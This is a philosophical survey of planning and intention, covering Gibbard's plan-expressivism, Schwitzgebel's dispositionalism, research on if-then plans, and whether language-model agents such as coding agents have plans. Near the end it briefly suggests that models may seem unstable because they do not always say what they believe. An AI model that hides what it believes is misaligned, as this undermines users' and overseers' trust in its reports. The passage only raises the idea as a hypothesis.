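A plan and a belief together make a complete state of mind about this tiny world, which Gibbard calls a *hyperstate*. There are eight of them, and each includes a plan for the contingency that she thinks won't arise. Before she makes up her mind about anything, she has ruled out none of them. When she comes to believe that the bakery is open, she rules out the four in which she believes it is closed. When she accepts that *if* it is open, crossing is the thing to do, she rules out the two in which she believes it is open and plans to stay. Two hyperstates remain, and in both of them crossing is the thing to do. If she now also accepts that staying is the thing to do, no hyperstate remains.

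In general, a person's beliefs and plans are consistent if at least one hyperstate contains them all. She is committed to a claim if she would accept it in every hyperstate that she could reach without changing her mind, meaning that she comes to believe nothing she now denies. (The table leaves out ties. If a plan may also permit both acts, she has three options for each contingency, which makes nine plans and 18 hyperstates.)

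Morton, in *Gibbard's Principle of Commitment*, objects that nobody could be in a hyperstate. He has no opinion about whether the next prime minister of Canada will be a woman, and he knows it. If he reaches a hyperstate only by adding beliefs, he may end up believing that she will be a woman while still believing that he has no opinion. If he corrects the belief about his own ignorance, he has changed his mind. Morton considers marking the added beliefs, but a hyperstate could still include false beliefs about itself. It might contain the right answer for every case and also the false belief that some case is an exception. This threatens the general claims about "ought" that Gibbard wants to derive from what every hyperstate contains.

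The objection matters little for the bakery example, because we can treat the eight hyperstates as a way of keeping track of what her judgments exclude. Morton closes with a more important point, that many of our plans are reactions to our limitations and that we would make very different plans if we were less limited. Bratman's driver chooses her route at breakfast partly because she can't deliberate about everything at the junction. Someone who already had an answer for every contingency would have no decisions left to make in advance.

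### The same form as a policy

Each row of the table, such as "cross only if it is open", is also a policy in the computing sense, and the table courier carries a much longer policy.

Plans and policies differ slightly in form, but these differences don't separate the two. Someone whose plan permits either of two roads may choose the left-hand one every time, so the plan is not a policy of tossing a coin. But a programmer could write a rule that lists all the permitted acts. Daskal notes that "buy low, sell high" is defective as a plan because an investor can't recognize a low price until later. A policy that depends on something a machine can't detect has the same defect.

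Sinnott-Armstrong shows why the formal theory can't supply the missing difference. Someone could explain causal judgments by which combinations of causal laws and other facts those judgments rule out, and could account for valid arguments exactly as Gibbard does. Yet causal judgments may simply describe the world. So Gibbard must also explain how a person has to be related to a complete rule of action for it to be *her* plan, and not just a rule she has read or happens to satisfy. Bratman draws the same contrast when he distinguishes a plan as an abstract structure from the state of having one.

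Gibbard wrote in 1990 that someone who accepts a norm is disposed to avow it *as a result of* the workings of demands for consistency. The table courier's answers are consistent only because the compiler made them so. By Gibbard's definition, then, giving the right responses isn't enough for the courier to count as accepting a norm.

In his lectures *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, Gibbard (2006) separates three kinds of inquiry. Psychologists and other scientists study what goes on in people. Interpreters understand some of what goes on as beliefs, assertions and plans. In normative inquiry, we try to answer the questions that we can interpret people as asking. Gibbard says that he is interpreting when he describes a woman's thought that she ought to help as a decision to help. He does not explain in that passage what makes an interpretation right. The interpreter's task may not be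 purely factual, since *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (Gibbard 2009) follows Kripke in treating meaning as normative.

### Plans for being Caesar

Gibbard's theory includes many plans that nobody will carry out. Suppose one historian thinks Julius Caesar ought to have led his army across the Rubicon in 49 BC, and another thinks he ought to have stayed on his own side. According to Gibbard, the historians have different plans for what to do in the case of being Caesar. Neither will ever be in that situation, so they will never show the difference by acting on their plans.

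A dispositionalist may reply that a disposition can exist without being displayed, since a glass that stays in the cupboard is still brittle. We know that the glass would break if someone dropped it. But if either historian were Caesar, exactly as he was, he or she would cross the Rubicon, because Caesar did. The supposed disposition to act in Caesar's place is therefore the same for both historians, although their plans conflict.

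The historian can be against crossing and still predict that anyone in Caesar's exact condition would cross. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) gives a similar case, in which a person lets neuroscientists implant a chip that controls what she does. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, so she predicts that she will go walking, but she has not decided to.

The dispositionalist can look for other ways in which the historians' dispositions differ. The historians would say different things about Caesar. This is good evidence, but Sinnott-Armstrong's students avow extreme libertarianism just to see whether they can defend it. The historians might also advise a living general differently, but a living general is never in exactly Caesar's position, and people sometimes give advice they wouldn't take.

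They may also feel differently. Gibbard gives the example of resenting someone who took a piece of cake he had hoped for. He reasons that she was within her rights, and his resentment may subside. He treats the judgment that resentment is unwarranted as something like a plan not to resent her, though he admits this sounds artificial because we can't choose our feelings. Similarly, the historian who condemns Caesar may be disposed to resent him on behalf of the Romans who died in the civil war.

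None of these dispositions is enough alone, but Schwitzgebel never required each attitude to have a single behavior of its own. We can also include dispositions to reason in certain ways. If the second historian decides that Caesar's enemies meant to kill him whatever he did, he may withdraw his verdict or look for a reason why it still stands. The whole pattern distinguishes the historians well, but it doesn't show that they are planning. It would fit equally well if they simply had different beliefs about what Caesar ought to have done. Neither of them looks for means to cross the river or turns down other engagements, as someone with an intention in Bratman's sense would.

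Gibbard's best answer is normative governance. The historian who thinks Caesar should not cross may one day be a club treasurer, voted out by a procedure she thinks unfair. If her verdict on Caesar makes her readier to hand over the accounts, it has influenced her own conduct, as one would expect of a plan. The connection is indirect, since it depends on which situations she finds similar, but a dispositionalist can include it in the pattern. It also takes us back to the tax evader. If someone argued about Caesar all his life and never acted differently because of it, it would be much more plausible to credit him with beliefs than with plans.

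Gibbard distinguishes what to do from what to *plan* to do, which further complicates planning for someone else's case. Daskal discusses Gibbard's example of Socrates, who can flee Athens or drink the hemlock. Gibbard suggests that a good way to plan is to defer to people one trusts. Xanthippe, Socrates' wife, might trust her own best judgment and plan to flee if she is Socrates. But she might also think that Socrates should trust *his* best judgment, and so should plan to drink. She would then approve of his plan and disapprove of his act, even though he is not mistaken about any ordinary fact. Daskal replies that any reason to defer to Socrates about what to plan is equally a reason to defer to him about what to do. This reply is persuasive when the question is what to do if one is Socrates. But people do sometimes admire how someone reached a decision they think is wrong, and Daskal grants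 that Gibbard's theory fails to capture a genuine kind of partial endorsement.

### Planning without reasoning

The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a different problem in 2006. Gibbard's planners might satisfy every rational constraint without reasoning about any of them. Imagine a woman whose brain automatically deletes any new plan that clashes with an old one. Her plans would always be consistent, and she could do everything they commit her to. But she would never wonder whether two of her plans clash, or treat the clash as a reason to drop one. It would be odd to credit her with judgments about what she ought to do if she could never ask herself whether they were right.

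Gibbard can reply that whether to keep a plan is itself a planning question. If a person notices that two of her plans clash and decides to give one up, she has formed a plan about what to plan, which his theory already allows. So he can describe a planner who reflects without adding a new kind of state. But in replying this way, he concedes that someone could have plans about what to do without having any plans about planning. Another blind mechanism could also produce the plans about planning.

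Gibbard does better to return to the public discussion he emphasized in 1990. A person who takes part in such discussion has to defend her position or change it when someone objects, "But yesterday you said the opposite." She then treats her own plans as things that may be mistaken, an ability that consistent planning alone doesn't guarantee. Pettit's objection therefore shows that consistent planning isn't sufficient for normative judgment, but leaves open whether normative judgment is a special kind of planning.

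### Judging without intending

In *Thinking how to live and the restriction problem* (2006), a commentary on Gibbard's book, Bratman doubts that a normative judgment is an intention, partly because of weakness of will. Suppose a woman judges at midnight that she ought to go to bed, but starts another episode of a television series. She plainly intends to watch it, since she fetches a blanket and ignores a message suggesting an early start tomorrow. If her judgment were also an intention in Bratman's sense, she would intend both to go to bed now and to stay up, knowing that she can't do both. She would then be muddled about what is possible, but she seems weak rather than muddled.

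People can also intend to do something without judging that they ought to do it. The driver who settled on Route 101 doesn't think she ought to take it, since she finds Route 280 just as good. In his lectures, Gibbard deals with such ties by dividing the question of what to do into two stages. A person first forms her preferences. If two options are equally good and better than the rest, she then picks one. Only the first stage is normative. Believing that an act is okay means ruling out preferring any alternative to it. A person ought to do an act if doing it is okay and not doing it isn't. The driver believes that both roads are okay and then picks Route 101.

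This is a good account of ties, but picking between tied options was Bratman's best evidence that intentions are more than desires and beliefs. By leaving picking out of normative judgment, Gibbard makes it look less like Bratman's plans and more like preference. That raises a new difficulty about the woman on the sofa. If her preference is whatever moves her most, she prefers to watch, and so she doesn't judge that she ought to go to bed. If a preference can lose to a stronger urge, Gibbard can describe her as he described Milgram's subjects, as accepting one thing while in the grip of another. The second description is more plausible, but it means that "plan" in his theory covers a state closer to an accepted norm than to an intention. Settling whether intentions are patterns of dispositions would therefore not settle what normative judgments are.

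### Deciding for Mary

In *Deciding for Others*, Ayars (2022) keeps the link between judging and deciding but gives up plans for what to do if one were someone else. Suppose someone judges that Mary should apologize. On Gibbard's theory, the judge plans to apologize if she turns out to be Mary. On Ayars's theory, the judge decides, for Mary, *that Mary apologize*.

This makes it easier to say how the judgment might show in behavior. Someone who has decided that Mary apologize may urge her to do it and stop making excuses for her. But no one can urge Caesar to do anything now, so deciding that he stay on his side of the river doesn't help the dispositionalist explain how that judgment would show in behavior. It is also odd to speak of deciding something one has no power to bring about. Parents decide what a small child will wear, while a stranger who "decides" what the child should wear seems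 only to have an opinion.

Shea argues in *Why Plan-Expressivists Can't Pick up the Moral Slack* that the decisions in Ayars's account must meet a constraint that judgments need not. Ann's brother Bob has promised to visit their lonely great-aunt, who can have only one visitor that weekend, but Ann knows he has booked a luxury getaway. She judges that Bob should visit and that, since he won't, she should. She can't coherently decide both that Bob visit and that she visit, because only one of them can. Yet her two judgments are coherent, and Bob is still at fault when Ann takes his place. Gibbard avoids this problem because he treats the judgments as plans for two different situations, being Bob and being Ann.

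Shea's second case is a problem for both theories. Claire's uncle is in the hospital. It would be best for her to drive there and visit him, but whenever she tries, she ends up in the spa next door. She could resist the spa, though she won't. If she stays at home she can call him, which is better than nothing, but she can't both visit and call. *Possibilists* think a person should do whatever is part of the best course of action open to her, so Claire should drive to the hospital and should not stay at home. *Actualists* think a person should do something if doing it would turn out better than not doing it, so they conclude both that Claire should visit him and that she should stay at home and call.

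No single plan for Claire could include both the visit and the call. If her judgments about what she should do are plans, the actualist's pair of judgments is incoherent, and Gibbard and Ayars's account of judgment is enough to refute actualism. Shea argues that a theory of normative judgment shouldn't settle a disputed question in ethics. A defender of Gibbard could treat the call as a backup plan for the case in which Claire won't visit. Shea rejects the parallel move about Ann, because once Ann knows that Bob won't go, she judges unconditionally that she should go, and still judges that he should. Claire's *intentions* do fit the backup reading, since she can settle on calling only by giving up the visit. But giving up the visit need not change her judgment. While she is on the phone to her uncle, she may still think that she should have driven to the hospital, although she no longer plans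 to go.

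## The return of dispositionalism and the psychological evidence, 2002 to 2024

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks that having or lacking a plan consists entirely in facts about what a person does and would do, feel and think. Once Claire is on the phone to her uncle, for example, she has stopped looking for her car keys and would accept an invitation to lunch, and nobody would think that she still plans to visit him. When Schwitzgebel wrote the 2000 draft of *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, published in 2002, most philosophers of mind held instead that an attitude such as belief requires a representation in the mind.

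### Matching a stereotype

Schwitzgebel proposed that to believe something is just to match the belief's *dispositional stereotype* closely enough and in the right respects. The stereotype is the cluster of dispositions that people would regard as characteristic of someone with that belief. He later applied the same idea to intending and the other attitudes. A stereotype can exist even if no one has thought about it before. Hardly anyone has considered what a nerdish love of squids involves, for example, but most could guess that it includes hanging up pictures of squids and having strong opinions about octopuses.

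The dispositions may be to behave in certain ways, to have certain experiences, or to enter other mental states. He calls the last kind *cognitive* dispositions, and they include tendencies to draw conclusions and to acquire new desires or habits. He does not write out the profile for intending to move to Hawaii, but it is easy to fill in:

| Kind of disposition | Someone in Chicago who intends to move to Hawaii tends to... |
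|---|---|
| Behavioral | apply for jobs in Honolulu, sell her winter coats, tell her sister that she is leaving |
| Experiential | feel a pang at the last snowfall, feel alarm at a high quote from the shipping company |
| Cognitive | wonder what to do about the dog, dismiss a two-year contract in Chicago without weighing it, treat the question of whether to go as closed |

No single entry is necessary or sufficient for having the intention. If the woman matches most of the table but keeps quiet at work because she might lose her bonus, she still intends to move. Schwitzgebel treats such failures as excused. His example is Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge but is too stingy to admit it to a thirsty guest. An excused failure is limited to a narrow range of circumstances, so Joe will still go to the fridge when the guest has left. If the woman also buys skis and signs a long lease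 in Chicago, her silence at work looks less like an excused failure.

Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule could separate excuses from real departures in every case. The lack of such a rule need not let a dispositionalist rescue any attribution he likes. Geologists don't list every exception, such as a frozen river, when they say that a river wears away the outside bank of a bend, yet evidence can still count against their claim.

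The account also explains why a moment of apparent decision is not enough for a plan. At a New Year's party, a man announces that he is moving to Hawaii this year and, as far as he can tell, he means it. But even as he speaks, he would turn down a cheap ticket and a job in Honolulu. Schwitzgebel calls such an experience a *wraith* of an attitude because hardly any dispositions accompany it.

### Plans, habits and cases in between

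Schwitzgebel can include everything Bratman says intentions do in the stereotype for a plan. Involving *some* cognitive dispositions isn't enough to make something a plan, since habitual worrying involves them too. The bread courier matches this stereotype and the habit courier doesn't, so the two differ in their pattern of dispositions.

The difference has no sharp boundary, because people match stereotypes to different degrees. Schwitzgebel describes Alfred, a manager who owes his career partly to an older colleague, Bertie, who has since retired in disgrace. Alfred sincerely tells his spouse that he is grateful, and before lunch with Bertie he can sometimes work up the feeling. He would react gratefully if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but not if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful, and he thinks that once we know how Alfred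 would react in each situation, there is nothing more to find out.

Someone can half intend to move to Hawaii in the same way. Every Sunday night she applies for jobs there and turns down invitations for next year, but for the rest of the week she shops for furniture and never thinks about leaving. Dennett might say two interpretations of her are equally good and leave the choice to the observer. Schwitzgebel would decline to choose. On Sundays she is disposed to act like someone who is leaving, and on other days like someone who is staying.

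His account gives some power to the people who ascribe attitudes, because they decide which dispositions belong to a stereotype. He writes that there is "a politics" in deciding what deserves a label such as "desire" or "believe". But what the woman would do on Sunday night does not depend on how anyone uses the word "plan". If people began to use it more strictly, she might no longer count as having a plan, even though she herself would not have changed.

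Stereotypes also overlap. A former neighbor of Schwitzgebel's, whom he calls Ethan, owned an expensive new pickup truck but said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan lived this way in general, we could say that he wanted the truck more than the education, valued it more or thought it more important. Schwitzgebel thinks these descriptions differ only subtly. Similarly, the profile for intending to move to Hawaii overlaps with the profile for judging that moving is the thing to do. In someone who always does what she thinks best, the overlap is nearly complete, which makes it easier to see why Gibbard would treat judging as planning. The overlap is much smaller in the woman who thinks she ought to go to bed but starts another episode.

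### Looking beneath the surface

This account is superficial in Schwitzgebel's sense because it covers only the pattern. He defends it with two cases in which the pattern and the inner structure don't match.

In one of Schwitzgebel's two cases, a brain scanner of the 22nd century finds a sentence meaning "giraffes are born six feet tall" where Andi stores her beliefs. Yet Andi would say that newborn giraffes are no more than three feet tall, and she would be surprised to hear otherwise from a zookeeper. Schwitzgebel thinks she clearly does not believe the sentence. In the other, aliens arrive from Beta Hydri and gladly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when they succeed, and they plan ways to get more. He thinks they value molybdenum over gold whatever is inside them, even if it is only balsa wood.

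Andi is less of a problem for representationalists than she seems, because most of them require a representation to play the right causal role. Hers plays none, like an entry in an IRMA agent that no process ever reads. The BetaHydrians are a better test, because someone who thinks attitudes require stored representations has to examine the aliens' inner workings before agreeing that they value anything. Schwitzgebel thinks this is unnecessary, since we ascribe attitudes to predict, explain, praise and blame, and the aliens' dispositions are enough for that. But he stipulates that those dispositions are stable. With real strangers we might have to look inside to find out whether their dispositions are stable, so inner structure would matter as evidence even if he is right about what valuing is.

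He also doubts that human minds have the structure that representationalists describe. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he attacks what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, a view in the spirit of Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. On this view, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge normally has a representation with exactly that content. The representation is either present or absent, and when she gets up to fetch a beer, her action is caused by specific representations and not by others that are nearly the same.

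In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel (2023) uses the name *Problem of Causal Specification* for the problem of saying exactly which of a person's beliefs caused an action. Suppose that Cynthia gets up from the couch for a beer. She believes that there is beer in the fridge, that there are at least three bottles of Lucky Lager in the door, that there is something cheap to drink in the usual place, and so on. If such beliefs can vary in nine respects, with ten possibilities for each, there are a billion beliefs to choose from in explaining why she got up.

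The *Problem of Tacit Belief* is to say which of the billion she has stored. Even one percent would be ten million representations about a few bottles of beer. Representationalists have answered that she stores a few core beliefs and can swiftly derive the rest. But people can also swiftly derive things they don't yet believe. A number is divisible by three only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can work out that 112 is not divisible by three, since 1 + 1 + 2 is 4, but few people believed it before doing the sum. The *Problem of Indiscrete Belief* concerns people who are partway between believing something and not believing it, much as Alfred is only half grateful.

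These problems are milder for plans. The woman who is moving to Hawaii believes the move will have countless consequences, but she doesn't intend them all. She knows she will miss her sister and wear out her sandals faster, for example, but she intends neither. People also often adopt a plan at a particular moment and in particular words, which makes it more plausible that they store it in some definite form. Even so, it is hard to see how a scanner could show whether she had stored "move to Hawaii", "be in Honolulu by June" or "get out of Chicago and live by the sea".

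Schwitzgebel allows that representations may underlie the dispositions. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he presents representationalists with a dilemma. If they say that anyone with the right dispositions thereby stores the right representation, they are dispositionalists who use misleading language. If they commit to a specific architecture, they may be wrong about the brain, and their theory will have less to do with what people care about when they ascribe beliefs.

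In an earlier post of the same name, *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism* (2016), he promised to abandon dispositionalism if researchers could one day point to the very structure a person has if she believes that her daughter is at school. He wrote more cautiously in a comment on the 2022 post that a perfect architectural theory would weaken his argument but might not destroy it.

### Evidence for stored representations

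Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that psychologists already have good evidence of such structure. They hold that a belief is a relation to a structured mental representation, and that people store beliefs in separate *fragments* that may contradict one another. The woman in Chicago might store both "I'll be in Hawaii next year" and "I'll be here next year", and use one on Sundays and the other during the week. Separate fragments would explain the divided behavior that Schwitzgebel only describes.

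They also think there is a fact about which beliefs someone has stored. Someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets, but not the belief that there are fewer than 127, should take longer to confirm the second, other things being equal, because she has to infer it. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate this delay from the time it takes to understand the question.

One of their experiments, from 1956, is closely relevant to plans. Experimenters asked some people to make a pile of the spades and clubs from a deck of cards, and asked others to make a pile of the non-diamonds and non-hearts. The two piles contain the same cards, but people given the positive instruction worked much faster and made fewer mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain that someone with the negative instruction who sees a spade must first translate "spade" into "non-diamond and non-heart".

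Both kinds of sorter follow the same policy in the computing sense, because any given card goes to the same pile whichever kind of sorter handles it, yet they seem to have different plans. The experiment is therefore a problem for anyone who identifies a plan with the acts it prescribes. It is less of a problem for Schwitzgebel, because working slowly and muttering "not a heart" over each card are both dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that he can list such differences but can't explain them.

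In a 2012 experiment, people read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". The experimenters then showed them a "3" *subliminally*, so that they weren't aware of seeing it. This made them quicker to respond to an "8", but a subliminal "8" did not make them quicker to respond to a "3". If reading the sentence had merely linked the two numbers, we would expect the effect in both directions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that people unconsciously apply a rule of logic to the form of the representation. This is better evidence of inner structure than the card sorting, but it doesn't show that a creature who reached all the same conclusions by another process would lack the beliefs.

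They also rely on an experiment that Festinger and Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants did the dull task of turning knobs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenters then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participants that it had been fun. Afterwards, people who had received $1 said they liked the task more than people who had received $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for $1 felt uncomfortable and relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun.

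Few people would expect this result, so it is unlikely to be part of any everyday stereotype of belief. Schwitzgebel allows scientists to revise stereotypes, and he could add a tendency to change one's mind in this way. The result also doesn't require a stored sentence, since it would fit a change in how people were disposed to feel and talk about the knobs.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's general answer to replies of this kind is that we should identify a thing with whatever best explains how it behaves, so if representations explain the regularities about belief, beliefs are representations. This works for gold, since chemists found out what explains its color and weight, and we no longer apply the word to other metals that look the same. It doesn't work for brittleness, which glass and biscuits share despite their different structures. Experiments could show that a plan is an inner state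 if plans are like gold, but only how humans come to have plans if they are like brittleness.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum favor the comparison with gold because beliefs cause actions. A brittle glass doesn't break until something knocks it, and they think its underlying structure then causes the break. Schwitzgebel leaves open whether dispositions cause anything. He can say that "she sold her coats because she intends to move to Hawaii" is as good an explanation as "the glass broke because it was brittle". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that such explanations help us understand and predict things, and deny only that they describe a causal mechanism. A dispositionalist can agree and leave the mechanism to psychologists.

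### Ben and the closed bridge

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill 2023) discusses a case of Schwitzgebel's in which a plan and a habit compete. Ben reads an email telling him that a bridge on his way to work will be closed. He may groan to his wife, picture the closed bridge and start planning another route. The next morning he sets off on his usual route anyway. Schwitzgebel places him between believing and not believing that the bridge is closed.

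Moore and Botterill think this groups Ben with people whose trouble is different. Someone who can't recall an old friend's name, Konstantin, but can pick it out from a list has stored the name but has difficulty retrieving it. Antonio feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend the idea in debates, so he has conflicting beliefs. Ben may simply believe that the bridge is closed and have a habit of driving over it, which he falls back on when he is half asleep.

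Many drivers would naturally explain their own behavior this way. The explanation is also more useful than saying that Ben partly believes the bridge is closed, because it suggests that a note on the steering wheel would help. But the difference between Ben and Konstantin's friend also shows in their dispositions. Ben would slap his forehead as soon as he saw the barrier, whereas the friend might stare at Konstantin's face for an hour without remembering his name. The case is evidence that planning and habit rely on different processes in people, but it does not show that Ben's plan to take the other route is itself one of those processes.

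Moore and Botterill's main objection to Schwitzgebel's account builds on Chisholm and Geach's point that no mental state leads to behavior on its own. Socrates believed that there was hemlock in the cup, and he drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6:30 in the morning may leap out of bed or pull up the duvet. Moore and Botterill conclude that the vast majority of beliefs have no stereotype at all. In their view, beliefs are information, which by itself inclines nobody to do anything. They compare Schwitzgebel's account to defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes by each means of transport, with an allowance for limping.

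Even if Moore and Botterill are right about belief, their objection has less force against a dispositional account of plans. Believing that it is 6:30 doesn't favor getting up over staying in bed, but intending to get up at 6:30 does. They contrast beliefs with attitudes, such as that of a man who thinks he is God's gift to women, and accept that personality traits have stereotypes. The intention to move to Hawaii seems closer to an attitude or a trait than to a piece of information. A woman who has it will look for some way of getting there whatever she believes about airlines, though those beliefs will affect how she travels.

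### If-then plans

Psychologists have also studied plans directly. Prestwich (2015), in *Implementation Intentions*, describes intentions much as Bratman does, as instructions people give themselves to end deliberation. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer distinguishes between a *goal intention*, such as finishing a piece of writing, and an *implementation intention*, or if-then plan, which links an occasion to a response. Gollwitzer (2015), in *Setting Ones Mind on Action*, gives the example of a writer who resolves to continue her manuscript whenever she sits down at her computer.

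In an experiment Gollwitzer and Veronika Brandstätter published in 1997, students agreed to write a report, within two days of Christmas Eve, on how they had spent it. The experimenters asked half of them to decide beforehand when and where they would write. About three quarters of these students finished in time, compared with about a third of the others. Since both groups had the same goal, the difference suggests that deciding when and where to write had an effect beyond that of the goal itself.

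Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011), in *Planning Goal Striving*, cite an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations for if-then plans, from a 2006 analysis of 94 studies with over 8,000 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with such a plan does better than about 74 percent of people without one. Some later estimates are lower. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 42 studies with 12,957 participants and found an effect of 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.41). By the same calculation, the average child with a plan does better than about 62 percent of children without one.

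For healthy eating, *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* lists earlier estimates of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, all of which also include plans that were not strictly if-then. The 0.26 estimate falls to 0.12 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor studies that find an effect. So forming a plan probably changes what people do, but usually by less than the Christmas experiment suggests.

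The effect supports a distinction between plans and habits, because people usually acquire habits by repetition. A student can become disposed, through a single decision, to write at her aunt's kitchen table on the morning after Christmas.

But the usual explanation of the effect makes plans look more like habits. According to Gollwitzer and Oettingen, people who form an if-then plan create a strong link between a cue and a response, so that the situation controls when they start. The habit courier sets off when the clock strikes noon, and so might a courier who had told himself, "If it's noon on Friday, I'll set off." Schwitzgebel can easily accommodate this, because he already counts tendencies to acquire suitable habits as part of the profile for a belief and could do the same for a plan.

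Counting who finished the report on time can't show whether the student has stored a sentence of the form "if *P*, then do *Q*", like the one about 3 and 8, as a representationalist might suggest, or has only a simple link between cue and response. It also can't show whether the link depends on the student's reasons.

An analysis of 642 tests, also mentioned in the review of diet studies, provides tentative evidence for both views. The effects were larger when people rehearsed their plans, as one would expect if they were building a habit, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, as one would expect if the response still depended on their reasons. A better test would remove the reason. On Christmas Day, experimenters could tell half the students that nobody needs the report any more, then see what those students do at the chosen hour. Any who still reached for a pen would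 have kept a habit that the plan created. If the hour no longer had any effect on them, that would show that the link between the hour and writing depended on the plan.

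## Fact or interpretation: philosophers on the plans of language models, 2023 to 2026

A language model generates text one *token* at a time, each a word or part of a word. Given "The cat sat on the", it converts each token into a long list of numbers, adjusts each list over many layers based on the tokens before it, and gives a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. To turn a model into an *agent*, engineers wrap it in a program that carries out some of its outputs as commands, such as to open a web page or edit a file, and adds the results to the text.

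Suppose a bakery owner asks a coding agent to add online ordering to her website. The agent writes a list: build an order form, connect it to a payment service, test it, and publish it. It then works through the list for an hour, and when the payment service rejects the connection, it finds another service. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that coding agents often write and follow such lists.

Philosophers who write about language models mostly discuss belief and desire and mention intention in passing, so readers must infer what these views imply about whether an agent has a plan or we only find it convenient to say so. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes about such systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. This is true of plans as well, since anyone who thinks that the table courier plans to fetch bread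 will find it easy to credit the baker's agent with a plan too.

### Plans as good explanations

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), ask what follows about language models if interpretationism is true. On their account, an interpretation explains a system's behavior well if it is easy to use and makes accurate predictions across many independently specifiable circumstances. "The apple fell because it wanted to reach the ground" is easy to use but, like an appeal to the beliefs of Dennett's lectern, predicts almost nothing.

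Attitudes explain language models better than they explain apples. Told that Lu is a professor of French history, a model may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. A full explanation would cite the model's training data and internal weights, but nobody could easily use it to predict what the model will say about Lu next. It is far easier to credit the model with a belief about Lu's job. This even helps when the model makes things up. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that interpretationists can attribute attitudes to language models without finding any special inner correlate, such as a particular neuron. (They find interpretationism attractive but do not claim to have proved it.)

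On this view, the list that the baker's agent wrote is only evidence of a plan. An agent that wrote a list and ignored it would not have a plan, but an agent that wrote no list could have one if it tested the form before publishing it and replaced the payment service when it failed.

However, the example of Lu supports only the attribution of beliefs. To justify attributing a plan, an interpreter has to show that "plan" improves on a description in terms of beliefs and desires, a gap that Stalnaker's definitions left. Suppose the agent has connected the form to one payment service and then finds another that charges slightly less. If it carries on without comparing them, "it has settled on the first service" predicts its behavior better than "it wants the best website for the baker". If it compares all the services again at every step, beliefs and desires are enough to predict its behavior.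 Lederman and Mahowald list intentions alongside beliefs and desires, but an agent could meet their criteria for beliefs and desires without meeting their criteria for intentions.

### Representing and settling

Goldstein and Levinstein treat inner representations and dispositions to act as separate questions, and they think the evidence for representations is much stronger. Their main example is a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program, called a *probe*, predicted from the model's inner activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that when researchers changed the activity corresponding to a black piece to match that for a white one, the model made moves that suited a white piece. This is good evidence that the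 model represents the board. But a player can know where every piece stands without having decided what to do, and Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious how to extend probes from belief-like states to goals.

The evidence about action is more mixed. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had already played the second role. Goldstein and Levinstein think behavior in such games suggests planning. This seems like weak evidence, though, because a player can adjust to what has just happened, as Ryle's mountaineer does, without settling anything about the next round. Coding agents are stronger evidence because they divide a large task into parts and return to the remaining parts after a setback.

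Goldstein and Levinstein see several obstacles to attributing attitudes even to these agents. One is that users set the agents' goals. The baker wanted online ordering, so a desire that we attribute to her agent is, in their phrase, "parasitic on explicit instructions". This matters less for plans than for desires. If the bread courier's wife sends him out for bread, the goal is hers, but he decides to take the ferry. Likewise, the baker chose the goal but may never have thought about payment services. We also can't assign the plan to a programmer, as we could assign the table courier's plan to his compiler, because nobody worked out the steps for this website before the agent did.

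They also object that each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, so an agent doesn't build up a lasting set of beliefs as a person does. But a plan only has to last until it is carried out, so an agent that finishes the website in an hour doesn't need to remember the baker the next day.

Longer tasks do require some kind of memory, which engineers can add. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes agents in a simulated town called Smallville, each with a file of its observations. Every day the underlying model, GPT-3.5, wrote a plan based on the agent's memories and goals. The program added the plan to the file, where it shaped the agent's actions for the rest of the day. One agent, whose goals included holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that almost every theory of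 belief and desire implies that such agents can have both. The stored plans also make Smallville a good candidate for a difference of state, since deleting the party from the file would presumably stop the invitations. As in an IRMA agent, though, the stored sentence is a plan only because of how the rest of the system uses it.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt rather than genuine deliberation about norms. An agent's apparent goals may then be a patchwork of its original training, its later adjustment, and instructions from the developer and the user.

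They suggest two replies. Perhaps each session creates a different agent, so the one you play chess with today wants to beat you and has no interest in the poem you asked for yesterday. Or perhaps all the sessions serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and models seem unstable because they don't always say what they believe. The first reply suits plans better, because a general wish to please does not determine which payment service to use.

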